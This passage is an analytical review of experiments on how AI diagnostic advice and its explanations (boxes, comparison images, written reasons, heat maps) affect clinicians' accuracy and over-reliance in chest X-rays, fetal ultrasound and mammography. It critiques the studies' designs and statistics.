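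But the AI alone would be right on 900, more than either group of physicians. On these figures, a physician with boxes does better than the AI alone only if the AI is right on less than about 77% of cases. Above that, the physician loses more correct answers by rejecting good advice than they gain by correcting bad advice. The exact threshold is uncertain, since physicians might behave differently with a more accurate system. A hospital that keeps a physician in the process to stop the AI's mistakes needs to know b, and this experiment does not show that boxes improve it.

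### Simple trust

To find out why boxes helped, the researchers devised a measure they call simple trust and describe as "reliance without verification". It is how closely a physician's final diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Fast decisions give large scores, positive for agreement and negative for disagreement, while slow decisions give scores near zero.

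Boxes produced more simple trust than comparison images did, by about the same amount whether the advice was correct or wrong. In RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, Chien-Ming Huang, one of the senior researchers, calls this trust a double-edged sword because it risks automation bias.

However, this measure can rise just because physicians agree faster. On a simplified version of the scale (percentage agreement divided by seconds), a physician who fully agrees after 20 seconds scores 5, and one who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores 10. The second may have checked less carefully, or may only have had less to look at. Unlike a box, a comparison image requires the reader to study a second X-ray, and physicians spent about four seconds less on advice with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Because most physicians went along with wrong advice under either explanation,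 shorter times alone would raise the average score. The result is therefore stronger evidence of faster agreement than of extra errors.

Perhaps more worrying, physicians did not slow down when the advice was wrong. With boxes, they spent 19.6 seconds on wrong advice and 19.0 on correct advice, and the times with comparison images were similarly close. A reader who notices a problem would normally be expected to take longer.

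### The missing group with advice alone

No physician in this experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so the results cannot show whether the boxes helped physicians or the comparison images hindered them.

Two related studies partly make up for the lack of a group that received advice without explanations. The eight X-rays and their advice came from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), in which 265 physicians received the same mixture of six correct and two wrong suggestions with no boxes or comparison images. That study counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct answer, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. This made its accuracy figures on wrong advice higher for a reason unrelated to explanations, so its results can't simply be used as the missing group.

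The same team, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, then tested arrows in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). They showed 223 physicians the same X-rays with only correct advice, and half of each physician's cases had an arrow pointing to the abnormality. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be chance, but they were already so accurate that they had little room to improve.

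This is decent evidence that marking the right spot helps non-radiologists when the advice is correct. It doesn't show whether marking helps them catch errors, because all the advice was correct, so agreeing with it always counted as being accurate. The study therefore can't distinguish whether the arrows made physicians better informed or just more gullible. The team deliberately left out wrong advice, partly because one or two errors in eight cases might have led participants to dismiss the adviser altogether.

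A small experiment with comparison images for lung nodules did include a condition with the model's advice alone. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge how likely 36 nodules on CT scans were to be cancerous. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another 12, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and sharpness of the edge, and for the last 12, they saw example images of each feature as well. Half of the model's ratings in each set were wrong.

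The radiologists did best with scores and example images together when the model was right, but worst with that combination when it was wrong. Scores alone made little difference when the model was wrong. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in the model's wrong ratings when they were given more explanation. A later paper on the model, *Proto-Caps*, calls the explanations persuasive. These results are what one would expect if comparison images make any answer more convincing, whether or not it is correct.

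The result is only suggestive because there were six readers and six wrong ratings per set. Each set contained different nodules, so harder cases may explain some of the difference. The radiologists also saw only a single slice, when they would normally scroll through the whole scan. Gallée and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the radiologists less confident and easier to influence.

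### Estimating the age of a fetus

In a University of Oxford study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers (who perform ultrasound scans) and one obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) to estimate gestational age from images of the fetal head. Clinicians usually do this by measuring structures such as the head's circumference and consulting a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do. They assessed the same 65 images in three rounds at least 24 hours apart, first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with explanations as well.

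The model, an adaptation of a design called ProtoPNet, works by comparison. It turns the ultrasound image into a grid of 49 positions, with a list of 128 numbers describing each. It also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same kind taken from small patches of training images. For each prototype, the model finds the position in the new image that resembles it most. The score for an age range c is then

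S_c = Σⱼ w_cj · maxᵢ s(zᵢ, pⱼ)

where zᵢ is the list of numbers at position i, pⱼ is prototype j, s is their similarity, and w_cj is how much that prototype counts towards the age range. The model answers with the range that has the highest score, usually about two weeks wide.

The explanation showed the four prototypes that contributed most. Each appeared as a heat map and a box on the training image, beside the matching heat map and box on the new one. The instructions described this as "this looks like that". Nicolson and colleagues had simplified the model so that four prototypes accounted for an average of 79% of the winning score. The display therefore shows most of the calculation that produced the answer, which makes it much closer to a faithful explanation than most heat maps.

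However, two patches can be close in those 128 numbers without looking alike to a person, so an explanation can be faithful to the model and still make no sense to a clinician. One sonographer complained that the boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image" and sometimes compared the back of the skull with the forehead.

| Round | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's prediction | 15.7 days |
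| With prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |

Clinicians clearly improved when they saw the prediction (p = 0.008), but the further 1.4-day improvement with explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The published test treated the rounds as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each clinician with themselves is more sensitive, but the 95% interval still runs from about 4.5 days better with explanations to 1.7 days worse. Clinicians also always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the gain.

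*Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier pilot with a single clinician. Predictions cut that clinician's error from 23.3 days to 9.2, and explanations reduced it by another 0.8 days. The effect of predictions on the ten later participants was a little over half as large.

The model alone was off by an average of 9.4 days on these images, so clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. When a model is more accurate than the clinicians using it, anything that makes its advice more persuasive will tend to reduce their average error.

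The study comes closest to separating good advice from bad by checking whether the model's estimate or the clinician's first estimate was nearer the truth. Reliance was appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was nearer and did not when it was further away. The share of appropriate reliance went from 65.8% with predictions to 69.2% with explanations, a difference within chance. In the last round, clinicians ignored a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one. Explanations did not clearly reduce this under-reliance.

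### Ten clinicians, ten responses

The average hides a wide spread. Six clinicians had smaller errors with explanations than with predictions alone, and four had larger ones. The changes ran from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. For five of the ten, the published results include how often their estimate fell inside the model's age range:

| Change in error with explanations | Agreement with the model, before and after | Comment on the explanations |
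|---|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | 49% to 98% | Improved trust and understanding |
| 7.1 days better | 29% to 37% | Showed where to look, but was sometimes completely wrong |
| 1.1 days better | 100% to 100% | Helped with the estimate |
| 0.4 days worse | 100% to 100% | Not very useful, since proven accuracy would be enough |
| 4.4 days worse | 97% to 69% | Lost interest and stopped revealing the predictions |

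The same display had opposite effects on the first and last clinicians. It led the first, who had been sceptical, to agree almost always with a fairly accurate model. It made the last distrust the same model, and that clinician became less accurate as a result. Distrust would have been the better response if the model had been poor. The clinician whose error grew the most, by 4.6 days, merely found it interesting to see how the AI had reached its estimate.

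Some of this spread is probably noise. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain more from AI when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the pattern was no longer statistically detectable when they used separate cases for each. Noise can create this pattern because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of images without help will usually do better on the same images the next time, with or without AI. In the Oxford study, two of the clinicians who improved most had agreed with the model unusually rarely in the second round, so they had plenty of room to move back towards the average.

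AI still affected the 140 radiologists differently. After a correction for measurement noise, the half who gained most from AI reduced their error by about 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the other half's error rose by 0.4. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would gain. These radiologists saw no explanations, so explanations cannot be the only reason that clinicians differ in how they respond to AI.

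Gaube and colleagues also reported large individual differences in their 2021 study, but each radiologist received wrong advice on only two cases, too few to show whether some were more easily misled than others. They found that 28% of radiologists rejected the wrong advice in neither case and another 28% rejected it in both. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong suggestion, about 25% would have rejected neither and 25% both.

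### Did trust predict reliance?

Nicolson and colleagues expected explanations to raise trust, and trust to raise reliance, but neither effect was clear. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though both changes could be due to chance. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

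The team measured reliance by how far each clinician moved from the first estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and settles on 23 has moved three-quarters of the way toward the model, which is a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that could again be due to chance.

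In the study, clinicians' responses to "I trust the algorithm" had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the change in their error once explanations appeared. With ten people, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to stand out from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. It does not report whether the clinicians who trusted the model more also relied on it more.

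Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be those whose error had fallen (a correlation of −0.74, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that people knew when the explanations were helping. They may be right, but they tested more than 40 questions and characteristics, and we would expect two or three to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Nothing they asked before the final round predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used those answers to decide who should see the explanations.

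## Written reasons against heat maps in chest X-rays

The Johns Hopkins experiment distinguished right advice from wrong advice, but an explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right, or right when the advice is wrong. An AI may correctly report pneumonia but describe a shadow in the wrong lung, or wrongly report pneumonia and describe a real shadow that has another cause. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) graded the advice and the explanation separately, and compared written explanations with heat maps.

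Their 85 participants had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. About 39% were in radiology training and 28% were in medical school, according to *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the experiment in more detail. Most of the rest were junior doctors or training in other specialties.

Each participant read 80 X-rays online: 20 with the advice alone, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map and 20 with both. The order of the four conditions was random. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia or atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and the participant rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". In every condition the advice was right on 14 of the 20 X-rays. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same network produced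 all the advice. Across participants, each X-ray appeared equally often in each condition.

The advice was always that something was present, so all of its errors were false alarms, as in the Michigan experiment. Participants also saw the advice before forming their own opinion, an order Kayser chose because it makes readers rely more on the AI. The over-reliance figures are therefore probably higher than if participants had formed an opinion first, and they can't show automation bias in the strict sense.

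### Grading the explanation separately

The network first predicted a finding. A language component trained on explanations from real radiology reports then wrote a sentence or two supporting it. If the network wrongly predicted pneumonia, the language component would still write reasons for pneumonia. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM.

Three radiologists decided by majority whether each piece of advice was right. They also scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. When the advice was wrong, they judged how well the explanation picked out findings relevant to that diagnosis. In one example, the advice about alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) was wrong, but the radiologists scored the written explanation highly. It described shadows on both sides of the chest and listed bleeding as one of four possible causes.

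An explanation could score well without being faithful, since the radiologists judged only whether it was clinically correct.

Splitting the explanations into a better-rated and a worse-rated half gives four combinations, which Kayser and colleagues name by their expected effect:

| Advice | Explanation | Name | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Better | Convincing | Whether a good explanation helps readers accept a right answer |
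| Right | Worse | Confusing | Whether a bad explanation puts readers off a right answer |
| Wrong | Better | Misleading | Whether a good explanation leads readers to accept a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Worse | Revealing | Whether a bad explanation exposes a wrong answer |

The hope that explanations will help experts catch errors usually depends on the revealing combination, while the fear that they will deepen automation bias depends on the misleading one. A study that grades only the advice does not separate these two cases.

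The researchers took the network's output for 160 X-rays and chose 80 that covered a wide range of scores. They did not write both a good and a bad explanation for the same X-ray. Because some images are easier than others, the effect of an explanation's quality can't be separated from the effect of its image.

### Over-reliance on written explanations

The thesis gives these accuracy figures, which are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between images:

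| Advice | Advice alone | Heat map | Written explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |
| Right | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| All | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

When the advice was wrong, readers given only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than readers given both text and a heat map, and between 6 and 7 points less accurate than readers given only a heat map (p < 0.05 for each). Readers were asked only whether the suggested finding was present, so every error on wrong advice meant accepting it. They accepted wrong advice in about 54% of readings with text alone and 46% with text and a heat map.

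Comparing text explanations with advice alone isolates the effect of the text. The drop in that comparison is 6.3 points, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p between 0.05 and 0.1). This is fairly good evidence that text increased over-reliance, and it is stronger than any evidence the heat map and marked region experiments found for those formats. But it depends on only 24 X-rays with wrong advice, and more readers would not make up for that.

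When the advice was right, text raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. On these figures, adding text to bare advice would improve total accuracy only if the AI were right on more than 90% of cases. Text also made readers worse at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted right advice 26.5 points more often than wrong advice when they saw the advice alone, but only 20.9 points more often when it came with text.

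Much of this agreement was hesitant. "Maybe present" counted as accepting the advice, and only about a third of positive answers in any condition were "definitely present". In a clinic, a doctor who answers "maybe" might order another test, which is a smaller error than treating a patient for a disease they don't have.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that assertive or human-like language may explain the over-reliance. Assertiveness seems the less likely explanation, since the published examples are full of hedges. The sentence about bleeding, for example, listed it as only one possibility. A hedged sentence may be more persuasive here than an assertive one, because it is hard to prove wrong and sounds like a real radiology report.

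### Good explanations of wrong answers, and bad explanations of right ones

Accuracy in the four combinations was as follows:

| Combination | Advice alone | Heat map | Written explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing (right advice, better explanation) | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| Confusing (right advice, worse explanation) | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Misleading (wrong advice, better explanation) | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
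| Revealing (wrong advice, worse explanation) | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |

Even in the advice-alone column, where readers saw no explanation, they were 7 points more accurate on right advice when the X-ray was one with better-rated explanations, so the images themselves matter. Comparing figures across a row is therefore safer than comparing them down a column. Even the rows aren't perfectly matched, because the researchers divided the X-rays by each format's own scores, but by the average score for advice alone.

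When the AI's advice was wrong, clinically correct written explanations did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 51.0% with advice alone to 40.9% (p < 0.05). Clinically correct heat maps also lowered accuracy on wrong advice, by about 4 points, but that drop could be due to chance. A correct explanation can therefore do more harm than a poor one, because the reader finds the shadow it describes in the image and takes this as support for the wrong diagnosis.

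When the advice was right but the explanation was bad, heat maps lowered accuracy by 5.5 points compared with advice alone, and the combination lowered it by 4.6. Readers with bad text were 1.1 points more accurate than those with advice alone. This probably has the same cause as the over-reliance. Readers seem not to have noticed when the text was poor, so it didn't make them doubt the advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 50.0% with bad text and 59.4% with bad heat maps.

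The statistical model supports the same conclusion, since the correctness of the explanation clearly changed how readers handled right and wrong advice when a heat map was present, but not when they had text alone. A heat map that highlights the space outside the lungs is obviously strange. But to check a sentence about faint shadows at the base of the lungs, a reader has to find the shadows and decide what they are, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

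These results may also explain why heat maps often seem to have no effect. When the AI's advice was wrong, bad maps raised accuracy by 5.0 points and good ones lowered it by 4.2, so the average barely changed. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. However, when Kayser and colleagues pooled the misleading and confusing cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with advice alone (p < 0.05). The 5-point gain from bad maps is also within the range that the Michigan result allowed. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022), an earlier comparison of explanation methods, also found explanations most effective when they gave people a reason to doubt wrong advice or trust right advice.

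### Did readers combine the text and the heat map?

When the AI's advice was wrong, adding a heat map to the text brought participants' accuracy back up from 46.4% to 53.7%. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants used both the visual and the written cues to judge whether the AI was right. The thesis adds that heat maps are tied to the image while text is more abstract, so each may make up for the other's weaknesses.

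The strongest evidence for showing both formats comes from the cases where explanation and advice matched (the convincing and revealing combinations). Accuracy in these cases was 76.5% with both formats, compared with 70.2% for advice alone, 72.0% for heat maps and 69.4% for text. This was the only clear benefit after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons across the combinations. The 10.1-point harm from good text on wrong advice was not statistically significant after the same correction.

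But a hospital can't choose to show explanations only when they match the advice, because it would first have to know whether the advice was right. In the mismatched cases, showing both the text and the heat map lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with advice alone (p = 0.06). Over all cases, readers scored 66.3% with both formats and 67.0% with advice alone. The heat map seems to have offset the harm from the text, but the two together were no better than no explanation.

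Adding the heat map cut acceptance of wrong advice by 7.3 points and of right advice by only 2.2, so the simpler account, that it made readers more sceptical of everything, doesn't quite fit. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened from 20.9 to 26.0 points, almost exactly what it was with advice alone. The heat map therefore appeared to help readers be selective, though this doesn't show that they weighed the two explanations against each other.

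Two other results count against that idea. When participants correctly rejected advice shown with only a heat map, they rated less correct maps as more useful, which suggests that they were using bad maps as a warning. This pattern disappeared when text accompanied the map, where the proposed explanation depends on it most. Reading times are also hard to reconcile with careful comparison. Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with advice alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Kayser considers it promising that the combination took no longer than text, but this could equally mean that readers only glanced at the heat map.

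Conflict between the two formats may partly explain the result. Several participants complained that the map and the text didn't always agree, and one said they pointed to opposite sides. That would confuse a reader, but also give them good reason to doubt the AI's answer. The researchers could test this by scoring how far each text and map agree, then checking whether readers caught more errors when the two conflicted. The published analysis doesn't do this, and the radiologists gave each pair only a single grade.

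### What readers preferred

Participants ranked the four versions at the end. Text had the best average rank, at 1.85, followed by the combination at 2.05, advice alone at 2.98 and heat maps at 3.11. Only 7% put heat maps first. Participants also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text, although both were right equally often.

Text was therefore the favourite format and the one with which readers caught the fewest errors. Heat maps were the least popular, yet readers caught about as many errors with them as with the combination. Readers found text easy to follow, and some liked that it mentioned uncertainty. One said it let them "rapidly decide" whether they agreed. But a format that makes agreement easier will tend to feel helpful whether or not the AI is right. Readers rated text 4.1 out of 7 for usefulness when they accepted the advice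 and 3.2 when they rejected it. For heat maps, the ratings were 3.2 and 2.9.

People found explanations more useful on cases they got right, so the ratings had some value. Still, a hospital that picked a display by asking its staff would probably choose text.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a later survey, covered a wider range of formats. Its 33 participants, described as physicians although 15% were medical students, rated eight formats and a version with no explanation. The formats were a heat map, a marked region, a written report, a chatbot conversation, and the four pairings of a visual format with a written one. Participants liked the marked region with a report best, scoring it 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.88 for being usable in practice. Heat maps alone scored 2.73 and 2.42, lower than no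 explanation.

Survey participants also each saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format. Wagner and Schlippe report that 50% trusted the false diagnoses across all formats. Even with the favourite format, 32% of participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, which seems to contradict Kayser and colleagues' result.

The conflict carries little weight, because each format had only one wrong case, so the effect of a worse explanation can't be separated from that of a harder X-ray. The paper also doesn't explain how trust in a diagnosis was measured, or whether the error rates for each format include the correct case. Only about four of the participants worked in radiology. The survey is more useful as evidence of clinicians' preferences. Like the larger experiment, it found that they like written reasons and dislike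 heat maps on their own.

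## Wrong advice in mammography, with and without heat maps

All the wrong advice in Kayser and colleagues' study was false alarms. In breast screening, missing a cancer is more dangerous, and several mammography experiments have included such errors. Most of these experiments use BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), the scale on which radiologists grade mammograms. It runs from 1, for nothing abnormal, to 5, for findings that very probably mean cancer. One step can change a patient's care, since a 3 usually leads to another examination within months and a 4 to a biopsy.

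Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured the pull of wrong advice that came without an explanation. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, though the researchers had set them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

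| Radiologists | Correct grades with right advice | Correct grades with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups scored within three points of each other. Experience made a difference only when the advice was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time. A department that tested its readers only on cases the AI got right would therefore see little difference between novices and experts.

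The figures overstate the clinical harm because only exact matches counted as correct. A radiologist who follows the AI from a 5 down to a 4 still sends the patient for a biopsy. The radiologists saw advice on every mammogram, so the two columns compare different images, and the ones with wrong advice may have been harder to grade. But the difference in difficulty would have to be extremely large to produce a 60-point gap.

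### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by having the same people read the same images with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, the UK's public screening service, graded 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI made by Lunit. They had a median of 14 years' experience, and cameras tracked their eyes. The AI outlined suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100, hiding any that scored below 10. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

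On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 alone but only five or six with the AI. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar finding from 2004, in which radiologists were more likely to miss an abnormality when computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI, had missed it too.

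The AI's false alarms did not reduce readers' accuracy. On the 14 normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader correctly cleared five or six cases instead of three. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers reported a false finding on it without AI, but only two did with AI. They may have found a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring.

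The readers may also simply have become less inclined to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Normal cases without marks would be the natural check, but there were only six.

Eye tracking offers some evidence about how the readers missed the cancers. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second without AI and 0.44 with it. On the false alarms, fixations shortened slightly with AI, from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers put less effort into searching when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The researchers also found that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. This counts against the idea that readers were merely hurrying through images they had seen before,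 since they would then have hurried through all of them.

However, the differences are tiny. Readers using AI spent about 25 seconds on a case without marks. Over that time, the lower rate amounts to a difference of less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. An overall rate also doesn't show whether the AI changed where readers looked, so that they never saw the cancer, or changed what they concluded, so that they looked at the cancer but moved on because the AI had not marked it.

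*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an earlier eye-tracking study of 12 screening radiologists, shows that the same habit can be useful. According to RSNA (2025), AI made those radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. More attention to marked areas leaves less for the rest of the image, so a cancer the AI doesn't mark is likely to get less attention.

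Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But they add that the software shouldn't mark more spots as a result, because readers needed 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks. They acknowledge that they tested one company's AI on readers who had little practice with such tools.

Missed cancers are a particular problem for explanations. If software only marks areas it classifies as suspicious, the reader has no mark to question when it misses a cancer. An AI that grades every mammogram can at least show a heat map beside a low grade.

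### Heat maps and half as many errors

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested heat maps with an AI that gave such grades. Their results are the most favourable to heat maps of any experiment that has measured errors on wrong advice separately. Six breast radiologists at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan each read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with the AI's grade, and finally with the grade and a Grad-CAM heat map.

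For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the AI's grade up or down by one category. That is 60 altered grades for each of the six radiologists, or 360 readings in each session with AI. In half of these the radiologist saw the advice first, and in the other half the radiologist graded the mammogram before seeing it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results:

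| What the researchers counted | AI grade alone | AI grade with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first: the radiologist followed the altered grade | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Reader-first: the radiologist gave up a correct grade for the altered one | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Pesapane and colleagues call the first result automation bias and the second anchoring bias, but other researchers use "anchoring" differently. *Why we still miss breast cancers* defines it as staying fixed on a first diagnosis despite conflicting new information. A radiologist who drops a correct grade because the AI disagrees is doing the reverse. *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) describes anchoring as starting from a position suggested by outside information and adjusting it until satisfied. By that definition, the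 AI-first readings are the ones exposed to anchoring, because the AI supplies the starting point. The reader-first result is automation bias in the strict sense. The AI-first result is over-reliance and may include errors that the radiologists would have made without the AI.

Radiologists may change a grade after seeing the AI's output for reasons other than deference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some radiology residents said they revised their first grades because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. A fairly similar number said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents kept the grade and changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A heat map might help radiologists catch findings they overlooked, because it shows them where to look again.

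Less experienced radiologists gave in to the altered grades more often. With only two radiologists at each level, the rates without heat maps were as follows (the middle row follows from the totals):

| Experience | AI-first | Reader-first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High | 30.0% | 28.3% |

With heat maps, the AI-first rate for the least experienced pair fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. AuntMinnieEurope notes that this was the largest absolute drop and takes it as a reason to teach junior radiologists about AI errors. But errors fell by about half in both groups, from 25 to 12 for the least experienced pair and from 40 to 20 for the other four radiologists together. The junior pair's rate fell by more percentage points mainly because it started higher.

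After the heat maps appeared, the two most experienced radiologists still followed wrong advice in about ten of their 60 readings of altered cases, down from 18. If the readings are treated as independent, this drop could be due to chance (p is about 0.08). A test that paired each radiologist's readings of the same mammogram would be more sensitive, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that the reductions at every experience level were statistically significant. But two people are too few to show how experienced radiologists respond in general.

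### Always the third reading

Every radiologist did the heat-map session last, after grading each mammogram twice, the second time with the AI's advice. The sessions were at least a month apart, but all three took place between March and June 2024, so the gaps can't have been much longer. A radiologist could easily remember a striking mammogram for a month, though probably not most of the 200.

The radiologists' memory of the AI may matter more than their memory of the images. In the second session, the AI gave an altered grade on three cases in ten. Nobody told the radiologists about the alterations, but as breast specialists they could have noticed that the grades were often slightly off and become more sceptical. They would then have resisted wrong advice better in the third session, with or without heat maps.

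General scepticism should also make radiologists reject more of the good advice. On the mammograms with unaltered grades, their accuracy was 86.2% when they read alone and 90.1% with the AI and heat maps, so they evidently hadn't begun to ignore the system altogether. But this comparison combines the effects of advice, heat maps and practice, so it can't rule out some loss of trust between the second session and the third. The Oxford ultrasound study had the same weakness, since explanations came last there too.

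The study could have avoided most of this problem by having a control group read the third session without heat maps, or by giving half of the radiologists the heat maps in the second session. It did neither, so the order of the sessions may explain part of the halving, but how much is unknown.

### Which answer did the heat maps explain?

A second difficulty is that the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's grade after it had processed the mammogram. A Grad-CAM map comes from the calculation behind a particular answer. AuntMinnieEurope describes the maps as showing the model's areas of attention, which suggests that they came from the calculation behind the original grade.

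If researchers change the AI's grade but not its heat map, the mismatch gives the radiologist a clue that someone has tampered with the advice. For example, the AI might grade a mammogram 2, meaning a harmless finding, and the researchers might change this to 3. The radiologist then sees a worrying grade beside a map that gives little reason for worry. Or the AI might give a 4 because of a small irregular mass, and the researchers might lower it to 3 while the map still highlights the mass.

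The AI's own mistakes would lack that clue, because the same calculation produces both the grade and the map. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, found plausible maps for false alarms on chest X-rays. Heat maps could therefore halve the errors that researchers inserted but do much less about the AI's own.

In the Michigan experiment, each heat map matched the rating beside it, and the maps brought only a small, uncertain improvement. This contrast with the Milan experiment is what we would expect if mismatched maps had helped the Milan radiologists, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the participants' specialty.

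There are two reasons not to put too much weight on this. First, Grad-CAM shows little about how strong the evidence is, so the maps for a 3 and a 4 might highlight the same mass in the same colours, leaving the radiologist little mismatch to notice. Second, Grad-CAM can produce a map for a category the model did not choose, provided that the model scores each category separately. If the researchers did that for the altered grades, the radiologists saw maps that fitted the wrong advice, and the result would be much more impressive.

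### Why the two odds ratios differ

The size of the benefit is also less clear than the raw counts suggest. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. For AI-first readings, the odds of following the altered grade were 65 to 115 without heat maps and 32 to 148 with them. The odds ratio is therefore

(32 ÷ 148) / (65 ÷ 115) = 0.216 / 0.565 = 0.38

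where 1 would mean no effect and smaller numbers mean fewer errors with heat maps. For reader-first readings, the same calculation gives 0.41. But the adjusted odds ratios that AuntMinnieEurope reports are closer to 1, at 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71) and 0.61 (0.48 to 0.78).

Starting from an error rate of 36.1%, an odds ratio of 0.38 lowers the rate to 17.8%, which means heat maps prevented half of the errors. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower it only to about 24%, which would mean they prevented a third.

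The adjusted figures come from mixed-effects models, which account for differences between radiologists and between mammograms. This adjustment is unlikely to explain the gap. If every radiologist read the same altered cases in both sessions, skill and difficulty were already balanced between the two conditions. Accounting for them would normally move an odds ratio further from 1, but here it moved closer. No model could have corrected for the order of the sessions, because the third session was always the one with heat maps.

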